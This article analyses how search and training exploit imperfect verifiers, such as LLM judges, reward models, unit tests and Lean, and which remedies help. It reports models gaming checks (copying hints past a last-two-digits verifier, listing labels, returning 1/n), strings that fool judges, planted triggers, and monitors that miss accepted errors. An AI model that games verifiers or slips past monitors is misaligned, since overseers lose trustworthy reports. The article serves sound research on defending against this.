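One can run the verifier five times on each of 200 wrong candidates. Suppose it accepts 10% of the time overall. If its errors are random and independent across runs, a candidate fails all five runs with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so about 118 candidates never pass. A candidate passes exactly once with probability 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.33, which gives about 66 candidates, and passes all five runs with probability 1 in 100,000. If the 10% comes from a blind spot instead, 20 candidates pass every time and 180 never do.

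| Runs passed, out of five | Fresh noise | Blind spot | Some of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 118 | 180 | 145 |
| 1 | 66 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | under 1 |
| 4 | under 1 | 0 | under 1 |
| 5 | under 1 | 20 | 10 |

In the last column, 10 candidates always pass and the other 190 pass 5.3% of the time, so the average pass rate is again 10%. The 10 that always pass create a second peak at five.

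Two runs of the verifier on each candidate are enough for a rough answer. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, the variance of θ is the share of candidates that pass both runs minus the square of the average pass rate. With 200 candidates and an average pass rate of 10%, about 2 would pass both runs if errors were independent between runs, and about 20 would if the same errors repeated.

The test can easily miss a rare blind spot. If 1 in 1,000 wrong candidates falls in the blind spot, a sample needs about 3,000 wrong candidates to have a 95% chance of including at least one from it.

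Assuming that a language model judge is deterministic is also risky. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. But *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) summarises earlier findings that GPT-4o's verdicts on pairs of answers were not fully consistent even at temperature zero. Open-weight judges on researchers' own machines did not vary at zero but varied substantially above it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) cites accuracy swings of up to 15% when researchers repeated eight tasks with five nominally deterministic models. A judge's verdicts can therefore vary randomly between runs even when its users expect them not to. Users can also mistake a noisy judge for a consistent one, because a system that stores and reuses verdicts will return the same one each time.

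Averaging a verifier's repeated verdicts doesn't remove errors it makes consistently. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge at temperature 1.0 agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time. A preference for whichever answer came first could still skew the majority verdict over repeated trials.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found a similar pattern in numerical scores. Over ten runs, one judge's scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the measure. The standard deviation across three judges was 0.100 to 0.221, which the paper takes as evidence of systematic differences. Part of that spread may not affect a search, because a constant offset doesn't change which candidate ranks first. On one measure, for example, Mistral-Large-3 scored answers 0.075 points higher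 on average than GPT-4o Mini. Agreement between judges would not show which kind of error a verifier makes either, since Kohli's panel of nine judges was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

### Changing the candidate slightly

A deterministic verifier with frozen noise also accepts the same 20 of the 200 candidates every time, so rerunning it can't distinguish frozen noise from a blind spot. The next test is to make five versions of each of those 20 candidates, each with one small edit, confirm that all 100 are still wrong, and run the verifier on them. Under frozen noise, each version has a new random chance of being accepted, so about 10 of the 100 pass. If the candidates belong to a blind spot and the edits stay inside it, all 100 pass.

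Real verifiers will often fall in between. If a share r of the edited versions pass, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong candidates both before and after editing, the correlation between its verdicts on a candidate and on an edit of it is

(r − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1).

The correlation is 0 if 10 edits pass, 0.5 if 55 pass, and 1 if all 100 pass. It estimates how much of the error the candidates' descendants would inherit.

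If the verifier also has fresh noise on each run, some verdicts will change after an edit merely because the verifier ran again. *Behind Aggregate Scores* handles a similar problem when it changes a judge's design. It measures how often verdicts change between two identical runs and reports only the changes in excess of that rate. The same subtraction works when the candidate changes instead of the judge.

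The edits should include ones made by the generator, because those are the changes a search will make. A paraphrase by another model can remove the wording that fools the verifier, which would make a blind spot look like frozen noise. This would matter in a case that Gupta and Joshi describe, where researchers trained a model against a process reward model and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared once they rephrased the trained model's responses. The rephrasing showed that the reward depended on style, but the model had learned to reproduce that style.

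Testing a verifier on equivalent versions of correct answers can reveal systematic false rejections. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of one configuration's avoidable failures, and such a common cause is strong evidence of a systematic error.

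An easier version of the test compares several responses to the same question without editing any of them. The survey reports a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight such responses. But a hard question can make errors more likely on all eight even if the responses have no flaw in common, so this correlation is weaker evidence than one from controlled edits.

To find rare blind spots, testers can also try inputs that seem likely to fool the verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and generic opening phrases raised average false acceptance rates to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. These attacks can reveal blind spots, but not whether a search would reach them. Failing to find a blind spot is weak evidence of safety, since a process reward model that resisted gradient-based attacks still failed when researchers trained a model against it.

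### Following the search's own outputs

The remaining test remeasures the false acceptance rate every few rounds, using wrong candidates from the search itself. If the rate stays close to the rate on ordinary samples, the search is probably not moving into a blind spot. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of ordinary wrong candidates and everything in its blind spot. The overall rate is 10.1% when 1 in 1,000 wrong candidates are in the blind spot, and 55% when half of them are.

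The sample should consist of new proposals that the verifier has not filtered. Candidates from earlier rounds survived because they passed, so under frozen noise every wrong survivor passes again. A high pass rate among wrong survivors would therefore show only that the verifier repeats its errors on the same candidates, not that their descendants inherit those errors.

A rising false acceptance rate can also mean that the generator has become better at making plausible mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models as both generators and verifiers. The verifiers saw a problem and a proposed solution but no reference answer. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

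Gupta and Joshi cite these figures as evidence that a verifier's accuracy falls as the generator gets stronger. However, Zhou and colleagues compared different generators in the original experiment and did not follow one as it improved. They used only problems that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once, so the gap can't be due to the weaker model having easier problems. The verifier and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, which may explain some of the gap, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same general trend.

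In the cases examined, strong generators carried an early mistake consistently through the rest of the solution, while weak generators contradicted themselves. A verifier that relies on coherence will therefore miss more of the strong generators' mistakes. Some of the effect may instead be leniency towards stronger models' answers, as Iyengar found with reward models at a fixed acceptance threshold.

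Problem difficulty mainly affected how often verifiers rejected correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same study, verifiers wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. Both error rates measured on a fixed test set therefore depend on its contents. The rate of false acceptances depends mainly on who wrote the solutions, and the rate of false rejections on how hard the problems are.

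There is less evidence about what happens to one generator over time. The survey describes a model trained with a weak medical judge that scored responses against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend, and neither did the incomplete MBPP tests over 800 training steps. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They acknowledge that nobody has directly measured how far static tests understate exploitable errors during training.

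### A monitor that used the verifier

Tracking a production verifier's errors without an outside standard can go badly wrong. Rajput and colleagues show this in their cost-saving loop, where a cheap model trains on corrected versions of the answers that a verifier rejects. They used mathematics problems with known answers but hid those answers from the verifier. A separate program compared every delivered answer with the correct one.

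With Qwen2.5-7B as the cheap model and gpt-4o-mini as the verifier, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% in every round. The true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%, and the estimate didn't reflect the damage that training had done to the cheap model. Such an estimate misses every wrong answer that the verifier repeatedly accepts, so a steady estimate is no evidence that the answers are good. The experiment used a single training run, and another might turn out differently, but the gap seems too large to be an accident of one run.

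The share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted also rose with the size of the model that wrote them. On grade-school problems, gpt-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion, with no clear change beyond 7 billion. This supports Zhou and colleagues' finding, here with a verifier from a different model family. The total number of wrong answers accepted need not have risen, because a stronger model also makes fewer mistakes.

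A stronger verifier accepted far fewer wrong answers but rejected more correct ones. On harder problems, gpt-4o-mini accepted 42% of the 7B model's wrong answers, while gpt-4.1 accepted about 5%. But gpt-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones.

To explain why the monitor misses so much, Rajput and colleagues divide the cheap model's errors into a detectable share d, which the verifier rejects, and a blind share b, which it accepts. In their simplified model, each round removes a fraction c of the detectable errors, and a fraction γ of that improvement also carries over to the blind errors:

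d_next = (1 − c) × d

b_next = b − γ × (d − d_next)

Over many rounds, d falls to zero and b falls to b₀ − γd₀, where b₀ and d₀ are the starting values. This is the basis for the paper's conjecture about a lasting error floor. The conjecture is called blind-spot conservation because the blind errors stay at b₀ if nothing carries over. It assumes that the verifier's blind spot and the mix of questions stay fixed, but a real verifier's blind spot is likely to shift as the model's errors change.

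"Conservation" is a strong word for what happened in the simulation. Detectable errors began at 10.3% of answers, so the fall in blind errors from 33.4% to 24.9% implies a γ of about 0.83, and most of the improvement carried over. With real language models, the researchers measured both the estimated and true error rates directly, so the gap between them doesn't depend on the conjecture.

### What verdicts alone cannot reveal

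More sophisticated monitoring of the same verdicts would not solve the problem in general. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for training with a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. The monitor in the proof has access to every prompt, response, verdict, model parameter and gradient, but no other information about correctness.

An alarm based only on the training record has the same chance of detecting wrongly accepted responses as of raising a false alarm. Suppose two worlds have the same verifier, but every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. If training starts from the same model and uses the same random choices in both worlds, the model writes the same first response, the verifier gives the same verdict, and the model receives the same update. Every later step matches for the same reason.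 The complete records are therefore identical, so an alarm that sounds in one world also sounds in the other.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong is not enough to identify them. If the correct and wrong responses were swapped, the records would be the same, so any judgment a monitor makes about a response is right in one case and wrong in the other. The monitor's error rate is therefore at least 50% in at least one of the two cases.

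The swap also means that no update is guaranteed to make accepted errors less common without making correct responses less common. An update that does so under one division makes correct responses less common, but not accepted errors, under the other. This includes updates that use the common penalty for departing from the original model, which limits how far the model changes but does not favour correct responses over accepted errors.

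These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every possible division, so a monitor may still succeed on a particular task. A programmer who reads a patch and notices that it disables a safety check has information about correctness that the verdicts don't contain, and that information can rule out one of the two worlds.

Moya and colleagues also work out when accepted errors become more common. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong, so that correct responses have probability p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 90% while q rises from 30% to 60%, correct responses fall from 42% to 36% even though the reward has gone up. In their simplest example, the model chooses among one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response. The odds of the accepted error relative to the correct response then change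 at a rate proportional to

(1 − p) × (probability of the accepted error − probability of the correct response).

Whichever is more common at the start, correct responses or accepted errors, grows relative to the other. In larger models, the result also depends on whether the changes that make correct responses more likely make accepted errors even more likely. In one simulation, correctness improved when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when it started at 0.3, and fell throughout when it started at 0.5.

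### What outside audits add

An audit determines whether an accepted response is correct, which rules out every division that labels it differently. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the training. Let g be the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises acceptance fastest, and h the direction that makes the audited errors more likely. Their correction subtracts λ times the part of h perpendicular to g from each update. It therefore doesn't slow the immediate rise in acceptance, and any probability it removes from accepted errors moves to correct responses.

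Their theorem requires several conditions:

- The probabilities change smoothly, and correct responses and accepted errors both keep a positive probability.
- The audits cover every accepted error that the model has any chance of producing.
- The correction is strong enough to outweigh the push towards accepted errors from the verifier's reward.

For a bound on q over a whole period of training, the part of h at right angles to g must also stay large enough relative to q, with a constant κ setting the minimum. If D is the greatest pressure towards accepted errors during that period, then

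q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) × q(0) + (D / 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt)).

The initial share of errors fades, but continued pressure can keep some errors in place. With D = 1 and λκ = 5, the bound levels off at 5%.

Auditing every accepted response would often be too expensive. If responses are instead audited at random with a known probability, the correction can give each error found more weight to make up for those missed. With one response in four audited, each error found counts four times. The correction then has the right direction on average, but a small batch can still push the model the wrong way. The method can't account for responses that have no chance of being audited, and mistaken audits can weaken or misdirect the correction.

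In one test, a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also included a hint, a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct, so the verifier accepted responses that copied it. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when audits covered every accepted response and 95.2% when they covered a quarter of them. The researchers had built the blind spot into the task and had perfect audits, so the result shows that the method can work under favourable conditions.

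The theorem also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. If it does reject some, training can make those responses rarer, and total correctness can fall even while accepted errors decline.

### Search without training

The argument about identical records doesn't depend on updating a model's weights. If a search uses a fixed generator and chooses candidates only by the verifier's verdicts, then with the same random choices it proposes and keeps the same candidates in both worlds in every round. No pattern in its scores can then guarantee that accepted errors are detected, and no rule for choosing among accepted candidates can guarantee a correct one. The correction doesn't carry over directly to such a search, because it changes the probabilities with which a model writes its responses, and here the generator is fixed. The search would have to use audit results in some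 other way, for example to discard a candidate and its descendants.

Random errors are easier to expose than this suggests, because Moya and colleagues assume a verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same response. If a verifier accepts a candidate in one run and rejects it in the next, one of the verdicts must be wrong, and we can tell without an outside standard. Frozen noise can produce similar contradictions between two candidates known to be equivalent, such as a proof and the same proof with its variables renamed. A wrong candidate in a blind spot produces no contradictions as long as the reruns and edits stay inside the blind spot, so these tests can't distinguish it from a correct candidate.

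Outside checks are therefore most valuable on candidates that pass consistently. If someone checks 60 randomly chosen accepted candidates from the latest round and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of that round's accepted candidates are wrong. The result doesn't extend to later rounds, because the search may have moved into a blind spot by then.

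## Which remedies work against which kind of error?

Some remedies reduce how often a verifier errs on typical candidates, while others make the candidates that reliably fool it harder to find. In 2016, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano named the first aim reliability amplification and the second security amplification. Reliability amplification combines several copies of a decision-maker that fails occasionally into one that fails less often.

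### Reliability and security amplification

To improve reliability, Christiano proposed running three copies of a system that discuss the problem, each propose an action, and then vote. If each copy independently fails 1% of the time, two or more fail only about 0.03% of the time. The vote helps only if the sound copies can recognise each other's good proposals. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies that found different good answers cannot agree, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%. A verifier that only accepts or rejects avoids this problem, because all the sound copies give the same verdict.

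Voting assumes that failure is random on every input. On an input where most copies fail, voting makes failure more likely.

Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find a bad input rather than by how common bad inputs are. This measure suits sequential search, which can reach rare candidates quickly. In the earlier example with 100-bit strings, a search could reach a one-in-a-million blind spot in fewer than 1,000 rounds.

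Christiano's candidate method, meta-execution, splits the input into small pieces so that no copy sees all of it. Suppose a verifier accepts any text that contains a certain phrase. If a separate copy reads each word, and the other copies can only ask those readers questions, no copy has to see the whole phrase. The copies can also vary their own wording at random, so that an attacker can't rely on them to reassemble the phrase. If the phrase still appears occasionally, voting can remove those occasional failures. Christiano had no proof that this would work, and he later concluded that meta-execution could not succeed on its own. But randomising first and then voting can also be applied to simpler verifiers.

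### Rewriting and comparing candidates

Rerunning a verifier on the same text removes only errors that vary from run to run. Rewriting the text before each check can also remove errors that recur because of its wording. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and check each solution many times. In every check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs before looking for mistakes.

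On one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the same wrong answer and only one solution was correct. The correct solution scored 98% on average, and none of the 124 scored above 36%. Choosing the most common answer would have failed, however many solutions the model wrote.

Zhao and colleagues also had the model compare solutions directly. If the three best solutions scored within five points of each other but gave different answers, the model examined them in pairs and decided which was right at each point where they diverged. It repeated each comparison 100 times. This raised the number of correct answers from 457 to 467 out of 500 on the MATH dataset, and from 125 to 135 out of 200 on another set of mathematics problems. On MATH, the top three solutions had an average score of nearly 90%, so scoring them separately barely distinguished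 them. All these totals come from single runs, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

Comparing candidates can expose a mistake only where they differ. If a verifier's blind spot has filled the pool with descendants of one wrong solution, they probably all contain the same mistake, so comparing them won't expose it. A sequential search would need to keep some unrelated candidates for comparison to work.

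### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble checks each candidate with several verifiers instead of rerunning one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The seed set the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the part of the model that produces the score. Errors that depend on the seed are fixed within each model but differ between models.

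They tried three ways to combine the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose a wrong response scores 9 with one model and 1 with the other four, while a decent response scores 2 with all five.

| Rule | Wrong response, fools one model | Decent response | Wrong response, fools all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.6 | 2 | 9 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 2 | 9 |
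| Average minus half the variance | −2.5 | 2 | 9 |

The average ranks the wrong response above the decent one when a single model overrates it, while the other two rules rank the decent response higher. None of the three rules helps when all five models make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to penalise.

Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model as the true standard and mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then picked the best of up to 12,500 responses. As selection became stronger, true quality eventually fell with the plain average but not with either cautious rule. The ensembles ended about 75% above the average result of a single reward model, compared with about 30% without the mislabelling.

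The cautious rules reduced the decline in reinforcement learning but could not prevent it alone. Adding a small penalty for departing from the original language model prevented it with almost no loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger to prevent the decline, and it lowered quality considerably.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. It compared ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage of training with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model rated the selected summaries above ordinary ones 85.3% of the time when a single model selected them, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when an ensemble with separate pretraining did. The larger model had trained on the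 same preference data as the selecting models, so it may have shared some of their errors.

Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately still had shared blind spots. In the human preference data for an assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses used a list format. After training against the ensemble, the assistant used lists in roughly half of its answers. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes.

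The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Coste and colleagues used one model for both the training labels and the final grades, so the labels probably contained few systematic flaws for the five reward models to learn. Human preference data is more likely to contain such flaws, and training with a new random seed doesn't remove them.

### Learning which verifiers to trust

Later work combines different kinds of verifiers and gives the better ones more weight. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, which estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree. Weaver needs correct labels for only about 1% of the problems.

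A simplified version shows how this can work. Suppose half of the candidates are correct, each verifier is equally accurate on correct and wrong ones, and the errors of different verifiers are independent. If two verifiers have accuracies of ½ + d₁ and ½ + d₂, they agree with probability

½ + 2 × d₁ × d₂.

Suppose verifiers A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%. The products of each pair's advantages over chance are then 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06. The only positive advantages that fit are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, which give accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

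If B and C share a blind spot, they agree more often than this calculation assumes. If their accuracies are unchanged but they agree 80% of the time, the calculation gives estimated accuracies of 75% for A, 97% for B and 82% for C. A is the best verifier, but the method ranks it last because it counts the shared mistakes of B and C as evidence that both are accurate.

Weaver nevertheless performed well in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, which used 33 reward models and language model judges to choose among Llama 3.3 70B's 100 answers to each question. Over four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average. Taking the most common answer gave 72.2%, and averaging ten leading reward models without weights gave 69.1%. At least one of the 100 answers was correct 91.9% of the time, so Weaver had little room to improve.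 Gains shrank as more verifiers were added, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard examples.

Weaver reached 72.1% on GPQA's science questions with the 70B generator but only 47.1% with an 8B generator and smaller verifiers, so its accuracy depends on the generator and the verifiers as well as on the weighting method.

Other panels provide far less independent evidence than their size suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten open-weight judges are worth 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agree. When the nine judges Kohli tested were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

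Adding a judge from a new model family helps more than adding another from a family already on the panel. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel to check product data for online shops, reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judge configurations are worth about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel outperformed every individual judge. With a correlation of 0.34, any number of judges from different families would be worth fewer than three independent votes.

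Some voting methods are also designed to correct for the causes of shared errors. Gupta and Joshi describe one that beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two short phrases known to fool judges. Researchers have not yet tested it while training a model against the panel.

### Checks that change from round to round

Evolutionary robotics offers an older approach. Researchers evolve a robot's control program in a simulator because testing thousands of programs on a real robot would take too long. The simulator is the verifier, and a program can score well by relying on a quirk of the simulator that the real world lacks. In 1995, Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved control programs for Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, with different amounts of random noise in the simulation. The programs transferred best to the real robot when the simulated noise was about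 as strong as the noise in reality.

Jakobi later developed this into a method for designing simulators. The designer accurately models only the features that the intended behaviour needs, and varies everything else at random from trial to trial. A controller that relies on one of the varied features works in some trials and fails in others, so selection tends to discard it.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar effect in 2018 with a learned simulator of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. They trained a controller entirely inside the simulator, then tested it in the real game, where the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. A temperature setting controlled how random the simulator's predictions were.

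| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At low temperatures, which made the simulator less random, the controller found ways to move that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It almost reached the maximum score in the simulator, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which averaged 210. More randomness made this trick unreliable and dodging more worthwhile. Too much randomness made the simulated game so hard that the controller learned less.

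Randomising a verifier can turn a blind spot into random error. Suppose a search picks one of four versions of a test suite at random each round, and each version has a different gap. A patch that exploits one gap has a one in four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing five rounds in a row is 0.1%, compared with 100% if the search always used the version with that gap. If three of the four versions share the gap, the chance is 24%, and if all four do, it is still 100%. Selection will therefore favour patches that exploit the most widely shared gap.

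The pass rate only has to fall far enough that honest candidates do better, even if it stays above zero, as when Egashira and colleagues made a trigger word work just half the time.

Gupta and Joshi report that varied checks worked for logic puzzles that ask for a general rule. The original checker tested only the labels that the rule assigned to the given examples, so trained models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. A verifier that also used restated puzzles with the same logical structure kept the reward close to true performance, but its designers knew which shortcut they had to block. Random variation alone may not be enough, as with the KernelBench program that always returned 1/n.

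### Checks hidden from the search

A team can also keep one verifier out of the search and use it only on the final candidate. The search then cannot adapt to that verifier, though it may still end in a blind spot that both verifiers share.

Checking the final candidate with a hidden verifier loses its value if the team restarts the search whenever that candidate fails. Suppose the main verifier has a blind spot that makes every final candidate wrong, and the hidden verifier accepts 10% of wrong candidates. After 20 restarts, the chance that at least one wrong candidate passes both verifiers is 88%. Fixed test sets lose their value in the same way when analysts reuse them, unless a method such as Thresholdout limits what each use reveals.

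### Selecting less strongly

If nobody can repair the verifier, the search can rely on it less. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the generator's candidates by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the top 1% if q = 0.01) instead of taking the best one.

This limits the expected harm even if nobody knows where the verifier fails. Let γ(x) be the probability that the generator produces candidate x, and let c(x) be its true cost, which cannot be negative. The quantilizer picks x with probability at most γ(x)/q. Multiplying by the cost and adding over all candidates gives

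expected cost after selection ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of an ordinary candidate.

Best-of-N has a similar bound with N in place of 1/q, so drawing fewer samples is a simple way to limit selection.

An earlier example had a blind spot containing one candidate in 1,000, with a score of 10 and a true value of −2, while ordinary scores were equal parts value and error. A quantilizer does as follows:

| Top fraction q | Chance of picking from the blind spot | Average true value |
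|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.21 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.52 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 1.28 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.19 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −2.00 |

The best of these settings is 1%, but a designer couldn't choose it without knowing how common and how harmful the blind spot is. The bound also gives little protection if ordinary candidates are already dangerous. If the verifier has only random errors of this kind, weaker selection just lowers quality. Without the blind spot, the top 0.1% would average 2.38.

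Repeated selection weakens the guarantee. If a search keeps the top half in each of ten rounds and builds every new generation from the survivors, the bound allows candidates in a blind spot to become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as common. Candidates that began as one in 1,000 could fill the whole pool. To keep the factor at or below 10 over 20 rounds, the search would have to keep the top 89% each time, so selection would give it very little guidance.

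### Penalties for unfamiliar candidates

A penalty for leaving familiar candidates limits selection more gradually. Language model training usually uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a search maximises score minus β times this penalty, it picks each candidate with probability proportional to γ(x) × e^(score/β). The exponential gives a very large advantage to a candidate with an extremely high score.

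In 2025, Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a stricter penalty for choosing among sampled responses. Let π(x) be the probability that the search picks x, let γ(x) be the probability that the generator produces it, and let C be the average of π(x)/γ(x) over the candidates the search picks. C is large if the search favours candidates that the generator rarely produces. If the verifier's mean squared error on ordinary candidates is ε², its average error on the selected candidates is at most √(C × ε²). Penalising C therefore limits this error. The best rule under this penalty picks x with probability proportional to γ(x) × (score − λ) when the score is above a cutoff λ, and never picks it otherwise.

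In the same example, the exponential rule with β = 1 picks from the blind spot 89% of the time. The linear rule with a cutoff of 2 does so 14% of the time, even though the ordinary candidates it picks are better, averaging 1.57 compared with 1.00 for the exponential rule. Huang and colleagues prove that with a suitable penalty, their method, unlike best-of-N, does not get worse as the number of samples grows. The guarantee depends on the verifier's average error on ordinary candidates. As with quantilization, it no longer holds if a sequential search uses each round's winners to define what counts as familiar.

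### Retraining the verifier

A team can also collect the wrong candidates that the verifier accepted during the search, label them as wrong and retrain the verifier on them. Gupta and Joshi describe a test with a language model judge that accepted responses containing only certain short strings. Retraining the judge on those strings reduced its false acceptances from an average of 655 per training run to 42, over ten runs. Retraining also prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused on two datasets.

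A new search against the retrained judges still found strings that they accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Before retraining, such searches in the same study had pushed false acceptance above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Retraining made the blind spots smaller and less reliable but didn't eliminate them, which is partial security amplification. It is unclear how much each extra round of retraining would help.

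Retraining can only correct mistakes that someone or something other than the verifier has identified, so a blind spot that no audit finds will remain. Retraining on candidates that the verifier itself accepted may reinforce its old mistakes. Retraining with a new random seed may also redraw some frozen errors, but that only changes which candidates they affect.

Unit tests can be improved in the same way, by adding tests for the faults they missed. According to Gupta and Joshi, auditing 16 samples per task was enough to predict where the MBPP tests would accept wrong programs, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those false acceptances. Having language models write the new tests is riskier. In another audit, 61.9% of the repair tests they wrote were defective and rejected the known correct patch, replacing false acceptances with false rejections.

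Using a perfect verifier occasionally helps less than one might expect. When Egashira and colleagues planted triggers in their arithmetic task, learning stalled. Using the perfect verifier on every tenth training step let the model learn, but with a delay. They had to use it on every second step to prevent a complete collapse, and even then the model kept using the trigger word. A search on a single problem could respond more forcefully by discarding any candidate the perfect verifier exposes as wrong, along with all its descendants.

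### What a formal proof certifies

A formal proof checker such as Lean comes closest to a perfect verifier. Its verdicts contain essentially no random error, and persuasive style doesn't affect them. Such a checker would help backtracking methods such as VGB, whose strongest guarantee depends on an exact final check.

Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and somebody has to translate the original problem into that statement. The translation can contain a blind spot. In Lean's natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 0 − 1 = 0. The statement that some natural number n satisfies n − 1 = n is therefore true, because n = 0 works, although a person might expect it to be false. A statement can also be vacuous. If it assumes that x is both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion about x follows.

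Such problems are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which it proved mechanically. The errors occur in both directions. Some statements were vacuous, a loophole that inflates scores, and others could not be proved at all, so every honest attempt at them fails.

If experts write the formal statement before the search begins, the search can exploit an existing mistake in it but cannot create new ones. If a language model translates each candidate answer separately, the search can also favour answers that the model translates badly. In one system that translated answers into Lean and then proved them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct.

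That level of precision can still be useful when the proof check adds independent evidence. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, models learned from their own most common answer to each problem, but only if that answer passed a Lean check. One model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56 it reached with correct answers as the reward.

### The remedies compared

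No remedy has been shown to handle every kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances during reinforcement learning, each on one task or with a few models. For sequential search, several entries below are based more on reasoning about mechanisms than on direct tests.

| Remedy | Fresh noise | Frozen noise | Blind spot | Where it fails |
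|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the verifier and take a majority | Removes most of it | No effect | No effect, or makes it worse | Wrong candidates that pass most runs |
| Rewrite candidates before checking | Reduces it over several checks | Reduces it | Helps only if rewriting removes the shared flaw | Flaws in the content |
| Compare candidates | Reduces it over several comparisons | Can reduce it | Helps only if candidates differ at the flaw | A pool of close relatives |
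| Ensemble with different random seeds | Reduces it | Reduces it | Little effect | Flaws in shared training data |
| Ensemble of different model families | Reduces it | Reduces it | Helps where the families differ | Errors common to all families |
| Change the check each round | Later rounds can remove it | Turns some into fresh noise | Turns it into noise if the versions differ | A flaw that every version has |
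| Hidden final check | Catches many errors | Catches many errors | Catches it unless both checks share it | Repeated restarts |
| Weaker selection or a penalty | Usually costs quality | Limits extreme errors | Limits how common it becomes | Many rounds of selection |
| Retrain on discovered exploits | Little effect | May only move it | Shrinks known blind spots | Exploits that nobody has found |
| Formal proof | Removes it from proof checking | Removes it from proof checking | Removes it from proof checking | A statement that misses the intended problem |
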